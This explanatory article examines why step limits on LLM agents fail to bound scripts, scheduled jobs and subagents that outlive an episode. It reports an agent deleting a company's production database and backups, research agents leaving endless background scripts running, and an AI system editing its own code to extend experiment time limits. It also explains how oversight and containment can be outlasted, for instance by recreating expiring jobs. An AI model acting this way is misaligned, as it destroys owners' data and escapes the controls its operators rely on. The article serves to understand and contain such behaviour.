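# Language-model agent actions that outlive the episode: scripts, scheduled jobs and spawned subagents

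## What a step limit on an AI agent counts

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running a command or changing a file, and ordinary software carries them out. The software returns the result of each action to the model, which uses it to choose the next one. Programmers call this cycle the agent loop. The model may never signal that its task is finished, so developers often limit how many times the loop can repeat.

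A step limit restricts only the agent's own loop. The agent can start things that keep running without that loop, such as a script on a server, a job scheduled to run every night, or a second agent with its own loop. Whether the limit keeps the agent's effects small therefore depends on what the agent has started.

### A task that takes four steps

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a documentation page for the Claude Agent SDK, describes a short coding job. The SDK is a library for building agents on the same loop as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. In the example, a user asks for a fix to the failing tests in a file called auth.ts. The model outputs a request to run the tests, and the software runs them and returns three failures. The model then outputs requests to read two files, the source code and the tests. On the next pass it edits the source code and reruns the tests, and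 all three pass. Its final output says that the bug is fixed and contains no further requests, which ends the loop.

Each of those requests is a tool call. The model only produces text that names a tool and gives its inputs; the library runs the tool. A step is one pass through the loop, with one model decision in it, and an episode is everything from the first step to the end of the loop. So the auth.ts job was one episode of four steps. Many products say "turn" instead of "step", which is a little unfortunate because "turn" also means a whole exchange with the user. OpenAI's *Running agents* sets a limit on the turns within a run and also describes the entire run as a single turn of the conversation.

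A single step can include several tool calls, because the model may request more than one at once. The auth.ts job made five tool calls in four steps, and the gap can be much wider. In *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, a post on LangChain's forum, a developer using the name nirgi logged a run with 17 model calls and 60 tool calls and was puzzled that it never hit its limit of 50.

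### The caps that ship today

In the Claude Agent SDK, the cap is an option called max_turns, and there is no limit unless a developer sets one. Anthropic tells developers to count every step that has tool calls, plus one for the closing answer. With a cap of two, the auth.ts job would have ended before the edit. With a cap of three, the model would have changed the file and the tests would have passed, but the run would then have ended with an error for running out of steps, without a closing answer. The edit would have stayed in the file.

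The effect of reaching the limit also depends on how the calling program uses the library. If the program asked for a single run, the library raises an error after delivering the result. If it keeps a session open and sends messages over time, the session stays open after the error, and the count restarts at zero for a message still waiting in the queue.

The OpenAI Agents SDK, OpenAI's library for building agents, sets a default limit of 10 turns. *Runner*, the reference page for the code that runs the agent loop, defines a turn as one call to the model plus any tool calls that result. Going over the limit raises a MaxTurnsExceeded exception, though a developer can supply a handler that returns a prepared answer instead, such as one asking the user to narrow the request. According to OpenAI's release notes, developers can also turn the limit off by setting it to "None", but omitting the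 setting keeps the default of 10.

LangGraph, a library from the company LangChain, counts super-steps. It represents an agent as a graph whose nodes are functions and whose edges determine which function runs next. A super-step is one tick of the scheduler, during which all nodes that are ready run in parallel. The "recursion limit" caps the number of super-steps in one run. LangChain gives the default for the Python version as 10,007 since version 1.1.4. The default for the JavaScript version is still 25, according to LangChain's *Graph API overview*. In both versions, exceeding the limit raises a GraphRecursionError.

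Super-steps explain the run that puzzled nirgi. As a reply in the thread sets out from the source code, one model call takes one super-step, and a whole round of tool calls takes one more, however many calls the round contains. A plain agent that calls its model *n* times has *n* − 1 rounds of tools in between, and the entry to the graph costs one super-step, so the run uses

1 + *n* + (*n* − 1) = 2*n* super-steps.

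Seventeen model calls use 34 super-steps, which is under the limit of 50. At the same rate, the JavaScript default allows 12 model calls and the Python default about 5,000. These figures are for an agent with no added functions. Developers can insert functions that run before or after each model call, and some of these also use super-steps. A limit of 50 allows 25 model calls in an agent without such functions, but only 16 in an agent with one function before every model call and another at the start of the run.

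The three libraries' defaults range from a limit of about a dozen decisions to no limit, and a number copied from one library to another will not mean the same thing. All three count passes through a loop, or something proportional to them, rather than what the tools did.

### From a bound on decisions to a bound on consequences

A cap of *N* steps limits one loop to *N* model decisions. It limits the total consequences only if no single step can have consequences larger than some fixed amount *b*, whether measured in requests sent, files changed, money moved or something else. The total then cannot exceed *N* × *b*.

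The premise looks safe enough for the auth.ts job, because reading a file or running a test suite has a limited effect that is over by the time the result comes back. The premise fails when a tool call starts detached work, meaning anything that continues, or can start again, after the episode ends. The consequences of that one step grow with time, so no fixed *b* covers them.

Suppose an agent has a cap of 20 steps. This is an ordinary figure, which Anthropic uses in sample code for an agent that runs once inside a container (an isolated software environment) on jobs such as fixing bugs or extracting data from invoices. In one step, the agent starts a background script that sends a request to a web service every five minutes. The command returns at once, the model receives a success message, and the step count goes up by one. The agent uses up to 19 other steps on other work, and the loop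 ends.

The script goes on sending 12 requests an hour, which is 288 a day and about 105,000 a year. No model makes any decision about any of them. If each of the other 19 steps can send at most *b* requests, then after *T* days the total is at most

19*b* + 288*T*.

The cap appears only in the first term. Cutting it from 20 steps to 5 changes 19*b* to 4*b* and leaves 288*T* unchanged. Something else may stop the script. It needs a machine that stays on, and if it runs inside a container that shuts down with the agent, it stops too, but then the container limits the script rather than the cap.

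Counting tool calls instead of steps gives a better measure of how much an agent has done during an episode. LangChain offers separate limits on the two, and nirgi's run would have counted as 60 tool calls or 17 steps. Counting tool calls makes no difference to the script, however, since starting it takes one tool call.

A lower step cap gives an agent fewer chances to start anything detached. This might help a lot with an agent that only gets into trouble after straying far from its task. It helps less when starting a process is a normal early part of the job, as when an agent has to launch a web server before it can test a web page. The cap can even cause a process to be left running. If the agent starts the server on step 6 and leaves the shutdown until the end, a cap of 20 steps may end the loop before the agent makes the tool call that would have stopped the server.

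### What can remain after an episode

Besides scripts, an agent can leave behind scheduled jobs and spawned subagents. The three should be considered separately because different measures work against each.

In April 2026 a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 took nine seconds to delete the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for managing rental businesses. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* relays the account of Jer Crane, the company's founder. The agent found a credential mismatch and responded by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud host. The volume held recent backups as well as the live data. The agent had found an access token that the company did not realise allowed this. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups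 in 9 Seconds*, an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor. The Verge advises some caution about the details, some of which come from the chatbot's own account, and adds that the company eventually recovered the data.

Nothing was still running after the nine seconds, so there was no process to find and cancel. The effect lasted because a deleted database stays deleted until someone restores it. A step cap would have helped only if it had happened to end the loop before that one call. The premise about bounded steps still holds here, since a single call cannot delete more than its token can reach. But when *b* is everything the company has stored, multiplying it by 20 gives no useful bound, and the useful limit would have been on what the token could reach.

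The five-minute script is still running, but what it does is fixed by code the agent wrote once. Anyone who finds the file can work out what sort of request it will send next week, even if the replies are unpredictable, and stopping the process stops the requests. Any harm builds up at a calculable rate.

Detached work can also call a model, which then makes new decisions after the original episode has ended. If the script started a new agent every five minutes, each also capped at 20 steps, there could be up to 288 × 20 = 5,760 model decisions a day, with every agent staying within its cap. Reading the script would no longer reveal what will happen, because the actions would depend on how a model responds to the script's prompt each time. Any of those agents might also start further work of its own. Scheduled prompts and subagents (agents that another agent starts to carry out part of its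 task) both work this way and are now standard features of agent software.

In a single 20-step episode, an agent might delete a table, start a script that copies data every hour, and schedule a prompt to check on the copying. The effects of all three actions can outlast the episode, but in a list of the steps, the three tool calls would look much like the other seventeen.

### What a cap is good for

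Step caps are still reasonable, and the companies that ship them mostly describe them in modest terms. The JavaScript edition of OpenAI's *Running agents* calls its cap a "safety limit" without elaborating, while LangChain's *GraphRecursionError* states that the recursion limit is meant to prevent infinite loops. LangChain advises that a developer who hits the limit unexpectedly probably has a cycle in the program, though a complex graph may reach it in normal operation.

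The companies want to stop an agent that is stuck in a loop. It runs a test, sees an error, makes a change that does not help, runs the test again, and would carry on all night. A cap reliably ends the loop. It also limits the bill, because each step requires a call to the model. The software company Narrative gives both reasons for the cap in its agent product, and suggests 3 rounds for trivial prompts and 8 to 15 for multi-step research.

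A step limit controls cost only roughly. The model receives the accumulated conversation again at every step, so later steps tend to involve more text than earlier ones, and reading one large file can add thousands of tokens (the word fragments by which model providers charge). Twenty steps can therefore cost much more on a large project than on a small one. This is one reason to limit spending directly, and Anthropic recommends a budget as a good default for agents in production.

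### Steps, money and time

A step limit counts only the steps in one agent's loop. It does not limit a script that the agent starts, because a script takes no steps, or a new agent, which runs in its own loop.

A spending limit covers some of the work that a cap on the main loop's steps misses. The Claude Agent SDK has an optional cap in dollars that includes spending by subagents. Once the total reaches the cap, attempts to start another subagent fail, and the software stops any background subagents still running. The total also carries over from one message to the next in a conversation, while the step count starts over. The software can count the cost of a response only after the response arrives, so spending can exceed the cap by that cost plus whatever the running subagents spend before they stop.

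The spending limit covers only what the software can track. Anthropic computes the figure from the token usage returned with each model response. The five-minute script calls no model, so it adds nothing to the figure, whatever it may cost the service at the other end. The figure would also omit the rent on a cloud server the agent had started. It would presumably miss a script that called a model directly through a separate account, since those responses wouldn't pass through the software that keeps the total. A spending limit on that account would cover those calls, but someone would have to know the account existed.

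The effect of a time limit depends on where the program checks the clock. OpenAI's library lets a developer set a timeout on an individual tool call, which helps when a command hangs. But launching a script in the background takes only a fraction of a second, so the timeout never triggers. The forum reply to nirgi includes code for a deadline on a whole run. Before each model call, a small function checks whether 30 seconds have passed since the start and, if so, ends the run cleanly. Because the check happens only before model calls, a slow tool call can overrun the deadline, and nothing performs the check once the loop has ended.

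A time limit of this kind would have done little for PocketOS, where the damage took nine seconds. For work that keeps running, though, time has an advantage over steps and tokens, because a script can run indefinitely without using either. If the machine's operator sets the deadline on the script itself or on its container, the limit applies whether or not any agent is still in its loop. For example, a script that sends a request every five minutes would send about a dozen before a one-hour deadline stopped it.

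## Background scripts that keep running after the agent stops

In February 2026 an agent named Ash was asked to put a timestamp in a file and then watch whether the file went stale. It wrote two shell scripts, neither with a stopping condition, started both in the background and announced that the setup was complete. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes the exchange as one case from a two-week study in which twenty AI researchers interacted with a small group of agents and looked for ways to break them.

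The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to messaging services, memory files, tools and a scheduler. Each agent had its own virtual machine (a simulated computer, here rented from a cloud host) that had 20 gigabytes of storage and ran around the clock. The agents had email accounts and talked to people and to one another on Discord, a chat service. They could run any shell command, in some cases with administrator rights.

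This was looser than OpenClaw's default settings and went against the project's security advice that agents are not meant for several users and that untrusted people should not be able to contact them directly. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this and call their setup "homebrewed". Ash and a second agent, Flux, used Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their "owner", in the study's terms, was a researcher called Chris.

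Ash never shut down, so "after the agent stops" here means after an episode ends. Each message to Ash started a new episode, and the two scripts kept running after the episode in which Ash launched them.

### Four attempts to create a loop

A user kept a conversation between the agents Ash and Flux going by stepping in every few messages. The exchange looked like an endless loop, and the agents' owner panicked and took Flux down. The researchers then made four attempts over Discord to produce a real loop, using requests from someone who did not own the agents.

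The first request was to look for recently modified files and keep checking until nothing had changed. Ash found one, checked again at growing intervals for about three minutes, declared the file system stable and stopped. All the waiting happened inside the agent's own loop, where a step cap or deadline could have cut it short.

The second request produced the two scripts. The researchers had designed it as a trap. They told Ash to write the time of its last check into a file and also to monitor that file, so every check would change the file. They expected Ash to get stuck repeating the checks. Instead, one script updated the file and the other monitored it, both in endless loops, which left Ash free to do something else. Presumably the monitor had nothing to find while the updater was running.

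The user then asked what would happen with ten files instead of one. Ash listed wasted resources, scripts competing for the same files, and processes that would be hard to kill later. Although it described these problems well when asked, Ash left the two existing scripts running and offered to build a version that would scale better.

Whether this was a failure is debatable, since the request to monitor a file had no end date and a human administrator might well have set up something permanent too. Shapira and colleagues criticize Ash more narrowly, for not asking whether anyone wanted permanent monitoring and for treating the job as finished once the scripts were running. The server also belonged to Chris, who had not made the request.

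The scripts saved the agent steps, since waiting inside the loop takes at least one step for every check. An agent with few steps left would have even more reason to choose a script, so a step cap could have the unwanted effect of encouraging background scripts.

The third attempt left nothing running. The user asked Ash to compare notes with Flux, and Flux misread its own Discord messages as coming from a second copy of itself. It began posting its source code in public to compare with the supposed copy. Ash described the mistake accurately but did not intervene, and after about six minutes Flux resolved the confusion and ended the conversation.

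In the fourth attempt, the user told both agents to act as relays, each replying to the other's messages with its thoughts and a follow-up question. The agents started with a question about how agents coordinate, then designed a coordination protocol and saved it as a reusable skill. Flux also used OpenClaw's scheduler to create a cron job to check for new messages from Ash indefinitely.

### One hour or nine days

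Two versions of *Agents of Chaos* (2026) give different durations for the relay. According to the first, a preprint dated 23 February, the agents exchanged messages for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, and the conversation ran for over a week before the owner intervened. According to the later text on the project's website, the exchange lasted about an hour on 8 February, after which the agents stopped their own relay jobs. That passage no longer includes the token figure. Accounts that give nine days follow the preprint.

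Neither version explains the change, but it seems likely that a check against the agents' logs turned up the shorter duration. The project's home page, credited to Shapira (2026) and others, reproduces a message of 22 February in which Chris Wendler, one of the researchers, proposes having Claude Code compare the case studies with the logs to make sure the reporting was accurate. The website text for this case now links to logs of the relay dated 8 February. The home page also gives 17 February as the end of the study, exactly nine days after the relay began, so the original figure may have come from counting the days between the two dates rather than from the messages, though this is a guess.

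The one-hour figure is the better supported of the two because it is later and comes with logs. It also changes what the fourth attempt shows, because in the revised account the agents ended the relay themselves, roughly as one would want, whereas in the preprint it ran until a person stepped in.

The website text still includes the preprint's statement that a relay task produced "an indefinite cron job" and its description of permanent changes to the owner's server. If the jobs that the agents stopped included Flux's polling job, as the home page suggests, then that job was designed to run indefinitely but did not. It may not have worked reliably even for the hour. OpenClaw's cron jobs often failed to run before an upgrade, which the website text dates to 10 February and the home page to 8 February.

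The relay used 60,000 tokens, which a coding agent can use reading a few large files. Over nine days, that averages about 280 an hour. The bigger concern was that nobody had given the relay a stopping point, and a relay between busier agents could use far more tokens.

The two shell scripts from the second attempt are now the strongest evidence in this case of an agent starting work with no end point. Both versions describe the scripts the same way, but neither gives the time when someone stopped them.

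### How often agents leave something running

Shapira and colleagues write that the agents readily created endless background processes in response to routine requests. At first, this seems hard to reconcile with their statement that, throughout the study, agents rarely set up cron jobs unless the owner directed them to.

OpenClaw lets an agent schedule its own future work, so an agent with a goal could write itself a list of intermediate steps and keep working through it. The researchers were surprised that the agents usually went back to their human operators for detailed instructions instead. Ash did so even though it had been told to act autonomously.

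The two statements are compatible if agents start detached work mainly when a request seems to call for it. Monitoring a file and relaying messages are both open-ended jobs, and a script or a scheduled check is a natural way to do them. If so, there is somewhat less reason to worry about agents setting up lasting processes on their own initiative. But both requests in this case came from a non-owner, so people other than the owner can trigger these processes. The early trouble with cron jobs also makes the evidence harder to interpret, since agents had less reason to use a feature that often failed.

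These cases don't show how often agents leave something running. The researchers say they were not trying to estimate failure rates. Their method came from security testing, where one concrete counterexample is enough to show that a weakness exists. Estimating a rate would require a representative set of requests and a count of how many left something running. Here, twenty people chose requests partly because they might cause trouble, which would raise the number of failures.

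Forgotten scripts could also be undercounted, because they don't show up in a Discord conversation and somebody has to list the processes on the machine to find them. To measure how often agents leave scripts running, a study could give them a few hundred ordinary tasks and compare the list of processes before and after each one. It would also need to test more than one model, since Ash and Flux both used Kimi K2.5 and the two agents that used Claude Opus 4.6 took no part in the looping experiments.

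Runaway scripts are older than OpenClaw. In August 2024 the Tokyo company Sakana AI introduced The AI Scientist, a system that generated research ideas, wrote and ran experiments, and drafted papers about the results. In one run it wrote experiment code that relaunched itself, and the number of Python processes kept growing until a person intervened. At other times, when experiments exceeded their time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Sakana recommended stricter isolation for the code the system ran.

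Sakana released a second version in April 2025. One paper written by that version scored high enough for acceptance at a workshop of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and Sakana withdrew it as planned. The relaunching script is best read as an early accident in a system with little isolation, but it shows that an agent can start an unlimited number of processes without anyone trying to trick it.

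### Why a script survives on Unix

Ash needed no special technique to keep its scripts running, because Unix-like systems such as Linux and macOS let a program continue after the program that started it has finished. For example, an agent could start the five-minute script from the earlier example on a Linux server with the command `./send.sh &`.

Every running program is a process with its own number, and it also carries the number of its parent, the process that created it. The agent software starts the shell, the program that interprets typed commands, and the shell starts the script as a child process. Because the command ends with `&`, the shell does not wait for the script to finish, and the step ends immediately.

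Next, the shell exits. When a parent process exits on Unix, its children keep running. The kernel, the core of the operating system, gives the orphaned script a new parent, normally init, the first process that the system starts. Init clears away the script's record after it finishes but does not stop it, so the script sends its next request on schedule.

The operating system has one mechanism for ending programs when their user leaves, the hangup signal. The name comes from terminals that connected by telephone line. A program that receives the signal ends unless its programmer has arranged otherwise.

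Which processes receive it depends on how Unix groups them. According to the Linux manual page *credentials(7)*, the processes started by a single command form a process group, also called a job, and the jobs that share a terminal form a session. Only one job at a time can be in the foreground and read what the user types. The process that created the session, usually the shell, is the session leader.

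According to the Linux man-pages' *setsid(2)*, the hangup signal goes to the session leader if the terminal hangs up, and to the processes in the foreground job if the session leader exits. The five-minute script is in the background, so it receives neither signal. But many interactive shells pass a hangup on to their background jobs before exiting, so closing a terminal window often ends those jobs.

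Two standard commands can keep a script running after its terminal closes. `nohup` runs another command so that it ignores hangup signals. According to the Linux man-pages' *nohup(1)*, output meant for the terminal goes to a file called nohup.out instead. `setsid` starts a program in a new session that has no terminal, so closing a terminal doesn't send the program a hangup signal. Agent software may not need either command, because it often captures a command's output directly instead of opening a terminal, and then there may be no hangup signal.

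People have used both commands for decades to keep a server running after they log out, so the commands are poor warning signs. A monitor that flagged every `nohup` would mostly flag agents doing what their users had asked.

Restarting the machine ends the script, because a process exists only in the memory of a running system. The script runs again only if something else starts it, such as a scheduler entry.

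### What stops it

The simplest way to stop a process is to send a signal to its process ID, but this stops only that process. Any other programs the script has started become orphans and keep running.

A signal can also go to a whole process group. This is a good way to clean up after an ordinary command, since child processes belong to their parent's group unless something moves them. But `setsid` puts a program in a new group as well as a new session. If the agent software signals the group of the shell it started, the signal will reach a test suite and its helper processes but miss a server that the agent launched with `setsid`.

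Linux has a more reliable grouping called a control group, which it uses to measure and limit the resources used by a set of processes. New processes start in the same control group as their parent, and starting a new session does not change that. If the agent software puts every command in a control group and kills the entire group at the end of the episode, it also kills the server. A control group can also limit the number of processes inside it, which would have stopped the AI Scientist's relaunching script from multiplying indefinitely. The protection is weaker if the agent has administrator rights, because it might be able to move processes out of the group.

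A container gives a set of programs its own view of the system, including its own first process. When that process ends, the kernel kills all the others in the container. Destroying a virtual machine goes further and removes the whole simulated computer. With either method, the person cleaning up does not need to know what the agent started or how.

Ash ran inside a virtual machine that was built to stay on around the clock. The isolation kept Ash's scripts away from the researchers' own computers but did not limit how long they ran. Such a machine limits how long background work runs only if somebody shuts it down, and nobody has a reason to do that when the assistant is meant to be always available.

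### Why agents need a background at all

Removing background processes would avoid the problem but make agents much worse at programming. Compiling a large program can take many minutes, and a web server has to keep running while the agent tests it. *Sema Code* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how an open-source framework for coding agents, built at the Chinese appliance maker Midea, deals with the problem.

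A slow command blocks the agent's loop. Killing the command with a timeout discards its output so far and can leave the agent's main shell locked, so that later commands get stuck too.

A command in Sema Code can end up running in the background in two ways. If the agent marks it as a background task from the start, the software launches it as a separate process and returns an identifier. If the agent runs it normally and it exceeds the time limit, the software detaches its shell session without interrupting the command, hands the session to a background manager and gives the agent a fresh shell.

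In Sema Code, a command's timeout limits only how long the agent waits. The command keeps running after that, which a developer might not expect. With a two-minute limit, a test suite that needs ten minutes can still finish, but one that has hung also keeps running.

The framework records whether each detached task is running, completed, failed or stopped. The agent can read a task's output or request its termination, and when a task ends, the framework adds a notice to the model's context so that the model can act on the result. The framework also caps the number of tasks that can run at once, which limits how many endless scripts an agent could have but not how long each one runs. Because an endless script never completes, the model never receives the notice that would remind it of the script.

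Wang and colleagues' design seems right for builds and tests, which nearly always finish. It would have put Ash's two scripts on a list, which is a real improvement over leaving them untracked, provided that someone reads the list.

### Leftover servers and test runners

Most reports of processes outliving an agent come from ordinary work rather than from traps set by researchers. Programmers have posted a number of them on the support forum for Cursor, a coding tool.

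A typical case involves a development server, the program a web developer runs to try out a site. In *Cursor occupying ports and not freeing up*, from autumn 2025, a user describes closing the agent's terminal and finding that the server's port, the numbered address where it accepts connections, was still taken. The reply on the forum called this a known issue. Cursor was killing the terminal process but not the server that the terminal had started, as one would expect from a signal sent to a single process.

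Leftover processes can cause problems more confusing than a blocked port. In *FastAPI run from agent mode left open*, one user found a web application still running after Cursor had closed. Another lost an hour or two to over a dozen hidden copies of a site. Changes to the page design showed up in the browser, but changes to the server code did not, apparently because an old copy was still answering requests. When the user asked the agent to investigate, it made the problem worse by starting another copy.

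Test runners cause similar trouble. The user in *Possible memory leak with test command* noticed that test processes from many finished conversations were still taking up memory. Cursor's staff confirmed that the agent's background terminal processes did not shut down properly after a session and said that a fix was in progress. The user worked around the problem by giving the agent a test command that did not watch for changes. Some test runners stay open by default and rerun the tests whenever a file changes, which is useful to a programmer at the screen but leaves an unneeded process running when an agent wants only one result.

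In the longest-running example, from *Agent shell commands survive after Cursor closes* (May 2026), a user with a Linux environment inside Windows found four test processes that had been running for 19 to more than 25 hours. Each was using about 100% of a processor core, for a total of at least 76 hours of processor time. The processes had no terminal and their parent was init, so they had gone through the sequence described above.

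Cursor's staff again recognised the bug. The software wraps each command in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what the command can touch. The wrapper could hang while starting up, the agent would try again, and nothing cleaned up the earlier attempt. The suggested workaround was to switch to an older terminal tool without the sandbox, which would prevent the orphaned processes but remove the limits on what commands could touch.

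A user of Antigravity, Google's coding tool, reports a problem like Cursor's in *Completed Agent terminal tasks remain Running and leave uncancellable high-CPU log processes*. The user says that the buttons for stopping a task did nothing and that the leftover processes had to be force-quit by hand. Separate tests have measured how often cancellation fails.

Like the red-teaming study, these support-forum complaints don't show how often the problem occurs. They do suggest a different cause. Ash chose to run something permanent, whereas in most of the Cursor reports the agent ran an ordinary command and the surrounding software failed to end it with the session. A better model would not fix that failure, though it might pick a test command that exits. Killing the whole control group at the end of each session probably would fix it, but would also kill any server the user wanted to keep.

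### When the machine disappears

Cursor also offers agents that run on virtual machines in the cloud. In June 2026 a user called durden reported the opposite problem with one of these agents, in *Cloud Agent running for >1 hour just disappeared*. The agent was running a Python script to import a large amount of data into the company's own system. The script ran inside tmux, a program that keeps terminal sessions alive when the user disconnects. After more than an hour, the terminal sessions and files vanished, and the agent showed no sign of noticing.

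Cursor's staff found that the virtual machine had been lost on the company's side. The service had built a new one from a saved snapshot and restored the conversation, so the agent carried on. The import process, the tmux sessions and any files not committed to version control were gone. Staff advised against relying on detached processes, because "they live and die with that specific VM".

Cursor's service replaced the machine twice more on 6 July. In the morning, its systems cleaned up the machine in the middle of a session. A few hours later the replacement stopped responding, and the service replaced it after about half an hour of failed retries. durden objected that an environment should not be temporary while an agent is still using it.

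Teardown ended the detached process along with its machine, without anyone having to find it first, which is what someone worried about runaway scripts would want. It would also have ended Ash's two scripts. But here it ended the one piece of work that the user wanted. Teardown also would not have removed any records the script had already sent to the company's system, so the import would have been left partly done.

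Staff recommended saving progress at regular checkpoints so that a restarted import could continue from where it had stopped. They also said that Cursor was working on environments that survive such disruptions better. Those environments would help durden, but they would also keep forgotten scripts running longer, because nothing about a running process shows whether anyone still wants it.

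## Scheduled jobs and agents that wake themselves

Restarting a machine ends a background script, but a scheduled job can resume afterward because the scheduler usually keeps its list of jobs on disk and rereads it on startup. Unix systems have had such a scheduler, cron, since the 1970s. Cron runs commands, while the schedulers in agent software more often send a prompt to a model, which makes new decisions each time.

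### From a sentence to a scheduled prompt

Cron describes repeating times with five fields: minute, hour, day of the month, month and day of the week. An asterisk matches any value. The expression `0 9 * * *` means 9 am every day, `0 9 * * 1-5` means 9 am from Monday to Friday, and `*/5 * * * *` means every five minutes. Expressions that restrict both day fields are easy to get wrong, because cron runs the job if either field matches. For example, `0 9 13 * 5` runs at 9 am every Friday and on the 13th of every month, not only on Friday the 13th.

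Claude Code uses the same notation, though its users rarely have to write it. In an example from Anthropic's *Run prompts on a schedule*, a user types `/loop 5m` and then asks the model to check whether a deployment has finished and tell them what happened. (A deployment installs a new version of some software on the servers that run it.) The model turns "5m" into `*/5 * * * *` and makes a single call to a tool named CronCreate, passing it the expression, the prompt, and whether the job repeats. The software stores the job under an eight-character ID. The model confirms the interval and the ID to the user, and the episode ends.

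The scheduler checks every second for jobs that are due. When five minutes have passed, it puts the stored prompt in the session's queue, where the prompt waits until the model has finished anything else it is doing. The model then starts a new episode, in which it might run a command to look up the deployment's status and report the result. If the model is busy for half an hour, it receives the prompt once afterwards, not six times.

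A user can also schedule a job by asking for it in ordinary language. Two more tools let the model list the jobs and delete one by its ID. A setting turns off the scheduler, which also stops existing jobs from firing.

### 40,320 decisions from one tool call

A Claude Code session can hold up to 50 scheduled jobs at once. A recurring job expires seven days after creation, when it fires one last time and the software deletes it. The period was three days when the feature appeared in March 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic turns Claude Code into a background worker with local scheduled tasks*. Anthropic explains that the expiry "bounds how long a forgotten loop can run", so unlike a step cap, it limits detached work.

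Seven days is still a long time for a frequent job. One that fires every five minutes fires

12 × 24 × 7 = 2,016 times.

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that each firing starts an episode with a cap of 20 steps. The week then has room for

2,016 × 20 = 40,320 model decisions,

all of them made possible by one call to CronCreate, and every episode stays within its cap. The original three-day expiry would have allowed 17,280.

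Few jobs would come close to the full number. A session handles one prompt at a time and doesn't make up missed firings, so all 2,016 firings happen only if every episode finishes within five minutes. A 20-step episode would have to average no more than 15 seconds a step. A check that finds the deployment unchanged might take only two steps, or about 4,000 steps over the week.

Because the main loop handles one prompt at a time, 50 jobs also can't produce 50 times as many decisions as one. They would wait in the same queue, and a week has 40,320 intervals of 15 seconds no matter how many jobs share it. Subagents are an exception because they can work alongside the main loop.

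Each job expires after a week, but a new job can continue the same task. Anthropic advises anyone who needs a job to last longer to cancel and recreate it before it expires. The model has the tools to do this itself, so prompting it to replace the job every six days would presumably keep the checks going indefinitely.

### Session, desktop and cloud

How long a job really lasts depends heavily on where it runs. Claude Code offers three places:

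| | Session task (`/loop`) | Desktop task | Cloud task |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Where it runs | The user's machine, in an open session | The user's machine, in a new session each time | Anthropic's servers by default, usually in a new session each time |
| If the terminal closes | Stops, unless the user has moved the session to the background | Continues while the desktop app is open and the computer is awake | Continues |
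| After a restart | Returns if the user resumes the session before the job expires | Continues when the app reopens | Unaffected |
| Shortest interval | One minute | One minute | One hour |
| Built-in end for a recurring job | Seven days after creation | No fixed date | No fixed date |

A session task stops when the terminal closes, so it is less durable than many background scripts. But since 15 April 2026, resuming a saved session restores its unexpired scheduled tasks, according to Anthropic's *Changelog*. Someone who closes a session on Tuesday and resumes it on Friday to ask about something else will also restart the five-minute check. Resuming doesn't restore background shell commands. A user can also move the session to the background, where its `/loop` tasks keep running without a terminal.

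Desktop tasks run only while the computer is awake. If it sleeps through several scheduled runs, the app starts one catch-up run when the computer wakes and discards the older missed runs. Anthropic warns that a job set for 9 am might therefore run at 11 pm, and suggests writing the prompt to allow for this. The app's form for custom schedules rejects anything more frequent than hourly, but a user can set a more frequent schedule by asking the model. A desktop task can change its own schedule or prompt, but the user must approve each change.

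A cloud task keeps running when the user's laptop is closed. It consists of a saved prompt, a list of code repositories and a set of connectors that link it to services such as Slack. A schedule, a call from another program or an event on GitHub can start it. In most runs, a classifier model allows or blocks actions that would otherwise wait for the user's approval. Some actions still pause the run until a person responds, and Anthropic says the saved prompt does not count as consent to anything during the run.

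A cloud task runs until the user switches it off or deletes it, or until it turns off automatically because the user's GitHub connection has been missing for 72 hours. A paused subscription puts it on hold. An hourly cloud task with a cap of 20 steps allows 480 decisions a day, far fewer than the five-minute job, but it would pass 40,320 decisions after 84 days and keep running.

The seven-day expiry applies to the jobs that are already the easiest to end. Anthropic recommends desktop and cloud tasks to people who want something more durable. Those people presumably choose them deliberately, but these tasks are also the ones someone could forget about for longest.

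### Loops that choose their own timing

If a user gives `/loop` a prompt without an interval, the model picks a delay of between one minute and one hour after each round, and the software prints the delay and the reason for it. The model might choose short delays while a build is finishing and longer ones when nothing is happening. It sets the delay by calling a tool named ScheduleWakeup, which schedules one future run.

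A fixed-interval job runs until someone cancels it or it expires, but in a self-paced loop the model has to schedule each round. When the task is complete, the model can call ScheduleWakeup with an instruction to stop. If the model neither schedules another round nor stops the loop before a round ends, Claude Code schedules one fallback round about 20 minutes later. If the model doesn't schedule another round during the fallback, the loop ends.

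Ending by default seems the better design for unattended work, because the loop stops if the model fails to renew it. The model still has to recognise when nothing useful remains, and typing `/loop` alone can make that difficult. This runs a built-in maintenance prompt, which has the model continue unfinished work, look after the current pull request (a proposed code change awaiting review), and, if nothing is pending, do cleanup such as finding bugs. A large program nearly always has another bug, so this work has no natural end.

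Anthropic restricts what this prompt allows. The model should start nothing outside the list, and it may push code or delete things only when that continues something already authorised in the conversation. The seven-day expiry also applies, so a loop could run at most 168 times with hourly delays or 10,080 times with one-minute delays. The actual counts would be lower because each round also takes time.

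Pressing Escape while a self-paced loop is waiting cancels the next round, but doesn't affect jobs that the user created by asking the model directly. If the user detaches from a background session with Ctrl+C while the loop is waiting, the next round still starts on schedule unless they press Escape first.

### A prompt or a script

The scheduled deployment check runs the same prompt every five minutes, but the model's next action depends on what it finds. The Decoder reports a more ambitious example from Thariq Shihipar, a developer at Anthropic, in which Claude Code checks error logs every few hours and opens pull requests for bugs it can fix. A script could email someone a list of the errors, but it couldn't write a fix for one that nobody had anticipated. The drawback is that the model's changes are harder to predict than a script's output.

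Docker's *Scheduler Tool*, which documents a scheduler for the company's own agents, argues that scheduling prompts is safer than scheduling commands. When a job comes due, the scheduler sends the agent an instruction and the agent decides how to act, under its normal tools and permissions, whereas a scheduled command would need "a second, unattended command runner". This is a fair point about scripts, which run with whatever access their account has and don't ask for approval. But permissions restrict which actions an agent can take, usually without limiting how often, so an agent that may open one pull request could open fifty.

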